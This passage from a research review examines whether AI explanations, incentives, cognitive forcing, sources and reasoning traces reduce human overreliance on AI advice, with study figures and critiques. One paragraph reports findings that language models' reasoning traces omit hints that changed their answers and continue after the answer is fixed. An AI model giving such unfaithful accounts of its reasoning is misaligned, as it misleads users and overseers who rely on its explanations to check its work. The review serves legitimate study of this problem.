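Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in many earlier experiments probably didn't. For example, reading an argument about a law school admission test question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question.

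They tested this account in five studies with a total of 731 online participants, who had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time without help. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

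In the first study, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), which are much harder to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The reduction in overreliance was probably large. If the published estimate is in log odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times higher without the path (95% interval 2.4 to 16).

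In the second study, written directions (such as "left, up, right") replaced the highlighted path. These contain the same information, but following them through a maze is tedious. People accepted wrong answers more often with written directions than with a highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation.

This last result is some evidence against the competence account. If any explanation made a machine seem more competent, the written directions should have increased overreliance. But participants had practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes, so the explanations may have impressed them less than they would impress people using a system for the first time.

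When the researchers made errors even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong answers. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer if they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

In the fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their payment to receive an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but the preferences matched the predictions.

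Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that crossed one. An explanation of a medical diagnosis or a credit decision seldom contains such a clear sign of error.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the role of effort as a formula. Suppose a person can either accept the machine's answer or solve the problem herself. She receives a reward for a right answer and pays a penalty for a wrong one, and solving the problem also costs her some effort. The expected values are:

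accept = P(machine right) × reward − P(machine wrong) × penalty

solve = P(person right) × reward − P(person wrong) × penalty − effort

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P(machine right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

For example, suppose she earns 8 pence for a right answer, loses 2 pence for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem. The last term is then 1/10. If she has an 80% chance of being right alone, she does best to accept the answer of any machine that is at least 70% accurate. This is sensible for her but bad for whoever needs the right answer. Even someone with perfect information about the machine will sometimes rely on it too much if checking takes a lot of effort and the stakes are low.

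Holstein and colleagues tested whether different payments would change this behaviour. They asked 180 people to identify distorted photographs, such as a blurred picture of an animal, within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, but no explanation. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they solved the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for solving it themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

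| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying the task | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but the differences in accuracy were only about 0.1 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly raised accuracy and the general bonus significantly lowered it, but differences this small would normally be far from significant with 60 people in each group. The study is good evidence that payments change how much people rely on a machine, but its evidence that they improve decisions is weak.

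Some participants also exploited the bonus by choosing to solve an image "independently" and then entering the AI's answer. Several said they did this for the money. When a bonus was available on every image, 45% of answers followed this pattern, compared with 17% without a bonus, though some of these people must have reached the same answer on their own. With the targeted bonus, people found the task more demanding and completed fewer images.

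### Thinking before seeing the advice

Instead of paying people to think, a designer can make it harder to avoid. Doctors use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgments, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions of it with an AI that gave advice about food:

- People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and could then change it.
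- People had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and gave figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants received this information immediately, some received it only through one of the three forcing designs, and some had no AI.

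| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). For the whole replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the results don't show whether deciding first works better than a simple delay.

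Overall accuracy did not improve, because people also seem to have made less use of correct advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures in the table imply that when its advice was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately, but about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. This loss roughly cancelled out the gain on the meals the AI got wrong. Cognitive forcing would be more useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people with no AI were still much better at finding the right ingredient.

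People rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without it). They also rated it slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use it, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people like the most effective designs least. Their main evidence is that participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could also reflect differences between participants, since people who trust AI more may check it less whatever the design.

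Cognitive forcing may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but only from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

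The errors in this experiment should have been fairly easy to spot by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients. When the simulated AI made an error, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that ingredient was visible in the photograph but missing from the list. Most people still accepted the wrong advice when it appeared immediately.

### Explanations that allow people to check the answer

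*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the machine's answer. Finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but checking a proposed path is quick. The machine can therefore do the slow search while the person catches its mistakes, and together they can do better than either alone, even if the machine is less accurate than the person. Computer scientists know many such problems, where finding a solution seems to take exponentially longer as the problem grows but checking one is fast.

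The same type of explanation can let people check an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But when a classifier labels a film review as positive, highlighting the reviewer's praise for the special effects doesn't show that the label is correct, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

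Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlighted features rarely help people catch errors. A machine can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may then reject the right answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself and so saves no time.

On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters less, at least for a single decision. A justification that does not reflect how the machine reached its answer is still useful if it lets a person confirm the answer. An exact list of the thousands of weights in a large model is faithful, but nobody could use it to check a particular case.

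To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the machine's answer. They judged that five did, including mazes and trivia questions, and all five studies found complementarity. People and machines achieved complementarity in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in all three they also achieved it when people saw just the machine's answer and confidence.

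The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. Without an independent measure of verifiability, a reviewer can easily judge an explanation verifiable simply because it worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as how much the machine outperformed people.

The maze studies are more convincing because they compare explanations within a single task. People relied less on wrong answers with a highlighted path than with written directions, even though both described the same route. Fok and Weld's argument accounts for this if verification is a matter of degree, as they say, and depends on how much effort an explanation saves. But the path was also easy to check on medium mazes, and there it did not reduce overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. In the food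 experiment, people could have checked the list of ingredients against the photograph but mostly failed to. A checkable explanation therefore isn't always enough, because people also need a reason to check it.

Some explanations help even when people can't use them to verify the answer. The confidence percentages given by the faulty robot in Wang and colleagues' study improved people's decisions, although a percentage cannot prove that a building is safe. Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must allow verification to be useful is therefore too strong if it covers confidence figures.

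People also can't verify many important decisions when they make them. No explanation can confirm whether a defendant will commit another crime in the next two years, because the answer depends partly on events that have not happened. Even the highlighted path can confirm an exit but can't rule one out. If the path crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist.

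Fok and Weld describe a harder maze task, in which a person must choose the exit with the shortest route. They expect that showing the route to the machine's preferred exit would not help much, because the person would have nothing to compare it with. They think showing the shortest route to every exit would help. They did not test this, but other researchers have tried a similar idea on other tasks.

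### Evidence for and against each option

An ordinary explanation supports the answer the machine has already recommended. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) instead proposes evaluative AI, in which the machine provides evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. The evidence could be scores for individual features or a language model's arguments for and against an answer. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation must make a very large number of decisions.

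Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with 302 online participants, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The system measured how strongly each fact about the house supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact if the option is true) / P(fact if another option is true)]

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses have an excellent kitchen, but only 10% of other houses do. An excellent kitchen is then four times as likely if the price is high, so it has a positive weight and counts in favour of "high". A fact that is less likely for high-priced houses than for others has a negative weight and counts against "high". The weights show how the model connects facts to prices, so they can be misleading if the model is wrong.

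Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was right about half of them. One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against all three options, also without a recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
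| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The error score depends on both whether people were right and how confident they were. People given evidence on all options did significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer.

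Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points, whether or not people saw evidence on the other options. But people who saw evidence for only one unnamed option also missed many right answers, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was meant to support. Adding evidence on the other options mostly solved this problem.

The benefit would depend on the model's accuracy. Compared with the group that saw recommendations, people who saw evidence on all options agreed with wrong answers 20.6 points less often, but they also agreed with right answers 6.6 points less often. If those differences stayed the same with a better model, the harm from rejecting right answers would outweigh the benefit of rejecting wrong ones once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This calculation favors showing evidence on all options, because it assumes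 that everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer found the right one.

Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Some noticed that two options had similar support and realised that the model was uncertain. But evidence can also clearly favour a wrong answer. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all options chose "medium".

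A second test was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people used 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people and could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The error score works much as it does in the house study, and someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

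| What participants saw | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the poor result for evaluative AI may be due to chance. With only four judgments per person, the study could also have missed real differences. But the results show no sign of the benefit that Le and colleagues found, and people who received a recommendation with no explanation had the best average score.

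The two studies differed in ways that could explain the results. In the second, people had to click buttons to see the evidence, and only 63% did so in every round. This fits the effort account, although the payments were fairly generous. The task also had only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants learned little about the alternatives that an ordinary explanation with positive and negative scores would not have shown them. The approach may work better when people must compare several options, and when they see the evidence without asking for it. Le and colleagues did not compare evidence on all options with a recommendation given without an explanation, so their study can't show whether the evidence is better.

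### Learning from outcomes

People can also learn when to doubt a machine by finding out whether its answers were right. Most experiments give them no chance to do this. Participants in the used-car study never learned the right answers, and those in the income study learned them only at the end.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 included conditions with feedback, in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

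The researchers compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A positive number means that people working with AI did better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Average difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
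| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference between the two kinds of study was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the machine is. For example, someone might learn that the machine is usually wrong when its explanation mentions a particular feature.

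This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for studies with feedback includes zero and comes from only 24 results. More importantly, the analysis compares different studies, and none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or a closer match between people and machine. The researchers repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues considered, and the results pointed in the same direction every time. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

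The positive estimate also doesn't show that the explanations helped. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone who worked with the AI received feedback, and people and the AI together did better than either alone, with or without explanations. People given both feedback and explanations can therefore do well even when the explanations do little.

Explanations did help people who worked with the faulty robot and could also learn from the consequences of their decisions. Those explanations contained specific signs of error, whereas highlighted words in a beer review gave people much less to learn from. The contrast suggests that feedback is most useful when something in the explanation differs between right and wrong answers, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

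Designers could also tell people where a system tends to fail, so that they don't have to find out by trial and error. An experiment by Rieger and others (2025), cited by Berger, Burton and colleagues, found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a control task.

Researchers would need to vary both feedback and explanations in the same task to find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful. They would also need to analyze later cases separately, because an average over the whole session includes the period before people have learned anything. Berger, Burton and colleagues had suitable data for this from only three studies. In those studies, people gradually learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

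Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. People learn most from feedback that is prompt and accurate, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

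## Do language models' written reasons help people catch errors?

People who ask a language model a question often never find out whether the answer was right. They have to judge it from the response, much of which is explanation. A language model writes its own explanation, whereas the highlighted words in a beer review came from a separate program that analysed the classifier. The model's explanation is written in the same fluent prose as its answer, and can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

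Users see these explanations in several forms. Many recent models write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Some systems show the whole trace, while those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, according to Palod and colleagues. A model can also write a justification after it answers.

Language models' written reasons may not reflect how the models reached their answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning traces of three leading models. The hints reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically did not mention this influence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the traces of nine open models often continue after the answer is already fixed inside the model.

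Many users assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

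As Fok and Weld argue, even an unfaithful explanation can be useful if it lets people check the answer. Participants in *Seeing the Reasoning*, a study by Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), said they used a model's reasons mainly to check its output and decide how far to trust it. However, a flaw in the reasoning doesn't always mean that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained very small models on school-level maths problems, and on the hardest ones, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The figure may be very different for large models, but the result shows that checking the reasoning and checking the answer are separate tasks.

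### Longer explanations make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. Some saw answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others saw answers by a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions.

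To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score, the AUC, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always rates right answers above wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it was a much better guide to likely errors than the explanations were.

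In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the models wrote explanations of three lengths. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words and the middle ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

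Both scores are low, probably in part because the researchers also varied how certain the model sounded, regardless of its internal confidence. People were much less confident when the model said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people's calibration and discrimination both improved. This result is promising, but the researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test a system that words its answers to match its confidence.

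Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

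Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to overconfident explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

### Sources and contradictions

In the think-aloud sessions, Kim and colleagues noticed that people looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. They tested both cues in an experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

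| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when sources were present.

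People still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources alone, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still usually gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and tended to be accurate.

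Sources can also reassure people who don't read them. When Theta was wrong, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though 68% of those answers were wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier research in which people tended to trust a model's output more when it contained references, even invented or irrelevant ones. The benefit Kim and colleagues found may therefore disappear if the sources are bad.

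Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. If contradictions do help people catch errors, they don't help much, since people still accepted about seven in ten of these answers. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

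Whether sources or explanations work better depends on how often the model is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 69.2% of the time with sources alone, 72.1% with an explanation alone and 74.2% with both. Explanations alone would do better than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time, simply because they make people accept more answers.

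### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compared the main forms of explanation on problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

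The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace. The third saw a different model's summary of the trace. The fourth saw a justification, written afterwards, that argued only that the answer was correct. The fifth saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not be.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

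false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

This differs from the share of wrong answers that people reject, which measures how many errors they catch. That share can be calculated from the other results. Because half of the answers were wrong, a group's overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. In the answer-only group, for example, accuracy was 53.8% and people accepted 60.9% of the right answers, so they rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong ones.

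| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 44% |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 42% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust of any group, although the paper says that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They suggest that the answer-only group lacked the knowledge to judge a bare answer, but the other groups had no more knowledge. The definition of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, offers a simpler explanation. People who saw the trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but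 many more right ones, which lowered the share that was wrong.

The figures also conflict with the researchers' conclusion that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers about 8 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was about 21 points both for people who saw the trace and for people who saw arguments for and against. d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong, was about 0.2 with the answer alone, 0.6 with the trace and 0.5 with arguments for and against. The trace seems to have helped people recognise right answers, while arguments for and against also led them to reject a few more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters more if accepting an error would have serious consequences.

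The study can't establish that any form of explanation changed how many errors people caught, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The difference between any two groups therefore has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Both the 6-point advantage of arguments for and against over the answer alone, and the 5-point disadvantage of one-sided justifications, are well within that margin. According to a separate set of error rates in the paper, the answer-only and trace groups both rejected 46% of wrong answers, which removes even the small gap between them.

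When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that the answer was wrong, in which case making traces easier to read could remove that warning.

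Giving people arguments for and against an answer resembles Miller's proposal to give them evidence on every option, but here a language model invents the objections. In one example, DeepSeek R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the reasons for doubt were that someone might misapply a rule about symmetry or make a slip in a later step. Nothing in the text showed that R1 had made these mistakes. A model can raise such doubts about any answer, so they might make people more suspicious without helping them find errors. This study showed no sign of that, since people who saw both sides accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer.

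Model-written arguments can influence people even on topics they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both. A poor argument against a right answer could therefore make that answer seem less plausible.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw summaries of a model's reasoning trusted the model more than people who saw only answers, but performed no better. Full traces from an open model made performance worse. Participants greatly overestimated their performance, whatever they saw. The result for full traces conflicts with Palod and colleagues' study, in which the trace group was more accurate, though that difference may have been due to chance.

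Reading a model's reasons may also distract people from their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers who screened candidates with advice from a language model. They saw no reasoning, or a brief or extensive version of it. Seeing the reasoning raised their trust but led them to make less use of what they knew themselves. That is a problem for catching errors, because people often need knowledge the model lacks to spot its mistakes.

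### Finding planted errors

Someone can reject a wrong answer without having found the mistake in it. To test whether people find mistakes, researchers can plant one in a known place and ask people to point to it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes, in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in every format, then added one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of the solutions. Each participant checked solutions to one problem in all six formats, some with an added error and some without.

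| Format | Preferred overall | Planted error located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

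Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning presented with a plan or as a series of smaller questions but are better at checking plain step-by-step text. The evidence for the preference is weak, since the percentages amount to 13 people who preferred the plan and 11 each who preferred the smaller questions and the plain text. Plain text got the most votes, 16, when the researchers asked which format was best for noticing errors.

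The comparison between plain text and smaller questions is also close. Each person judged each format only once, so the results for flawed and correct reasoning each come from about 25 judgments. The location rates of 95.5% and 90.5% match 21 out of 22 and 19 out of 21, and the two false alarm rates may differ by only three false alarms. The gap between plain text and the planned format is much larger and harder to explain by chance. But GPT-5 wrote a different text for each format, so the gap could come from length, wording or the position of the error rather than the plan itself.

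In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four randomly assigned layouts, with the same content in each. People who saw ordinary step-by-step text detected 73.5% of the errors. Those who could click through the steps one at a time, with matching colours for each number and a summary of the problem alongside, detected 80.6%. The rate was 82.5% for a layout like computer code and 85.6% for a diagram that linked each result to the numbers used to calculate it. People with the diagram were also the fastest, taking about 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for ordinary text.

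These results fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which explanations help when they make checking easier. They don't necessarily contradict Lim and colleagues, who varied how the reasoning was written rather than how it was displayed. But 450 of the 500 solutions in Zhou and colleagues' collection contained an error, so participants had few opportunities to mark a correct solution as wrong. A layout that made people readier to report errors, real or not, would score well in this experiment but could make their judgments worse where most solutions are correct.

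In both studies, people knew they were looking for errors, and the solutions had only a few steps, whereas real traces can be far longer. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tried to diagnose errors in models' reasoning and complained that it was long, repetitive and badly organised. They struggled when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas, and some searched the web instead of relying on the trace.

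The type of error also matters. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgments, participants missed the flaw and also reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of cases with a contradiction and 13.0% of cases with an invented detail.

Participants also reported an error more often when the reasoning was hedged with words such as "might" (50.4% of the time) than when it sounded confident (40.5%). These averages seem to include people who saw correct reasoning, so part of the difference could be that confident reasoning led to fewer false alarms.

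Park and colleagues then looked for the same flaws in the ordinary output of six models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common flaw was missing steps, which people had also noticed least. Some missing steps are not mistakes, though, because writers often leave out what they think is obvious.

Asking another model to check the reasoning may not solve this problem. The six models detected 70% to 94% of the planted contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Prompting the model specifically to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound explanations as faulty.

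### From older models to current ones

A fluent explanation makes people more willing to believe an answer, whether or not it is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations had this effect, and Kim and colleagues found that the presence of an explanation did. This also matches many experiments on older kinds of AI. Of the findings here, this one is the most likely to hold for better models, because it doesn't depend on the models being weak and better models write more fluently. The evidence that sources help comes from one good experiment with reliable sources, and the best way to present a reasoning trace is still unclear.

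It is harder to say how many of a current model's errors people would catch. With the best formats, people located 95.5% of the errors in Lim and colleagues' study and detected 85.6% in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the researchers had inserted those errors into short solutions. Palod and colleagues used a reasoning model's own mistakes on difficult problems, and people rejected only about half of them, no better than random guessing. The tasks differ in many ways, but studies with planted errors probably overstate how many of a model's own errors people would catch. This concern applies to Lim and colleagues' study even though it used GPT-5, because the errors in the solutions weren't GPT-5's own.

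As models improve, the errors that remain may also become harder to spot. Developers can easily find and fix an answer that contradicts its own figures, like the one about Brazil, but a missing assumption in a long argument is harder for both people and models to detect. Park and colleagues' results suggest such a trend but can't confirm it, because the study did not directly compare older and newer models.

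How often a model is wrong also affects which kind of help is useful. In most of these experiments, about half of the answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than the best models had even then, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and people respond as they did to Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against. Out of 100 answers, they would reject one of the two wrong ones, along with about 32 of the 98 right ones. People would presumably learn to trust such a reliable model more, but they might then check it less and miss both errors.

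None of these experiments tested people on a current model's own errors at their natural rate, and doing so would be expensive. If 2% of answers are wrong, researchers would need about 5,000 judgments to observe 100 reactions to errors. Palod and colleagues needed only 200 judgments per group to observe that many.

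## Do explanations help professionals in their own work?

The participants in most experiments on explanations are students or online workers. Professionals can check a machine's explanation against their training, and their mistakes at work have consequences, so they might use explanations better. But they may also need less help, or be too sure of their own judgment to accept it.

### Factory inspectors and radiologists

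The strongest results in favour of explanations come from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked at photographs of 200 circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. They had about ten seconds per board and could compare it with a picture of a faultless one. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant the board might be defective. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and others to also see a heatmap of where the defect might be.

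In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists used the same kind of score, with or without a heatmap, to judge whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion (an area of abnormal tissue).

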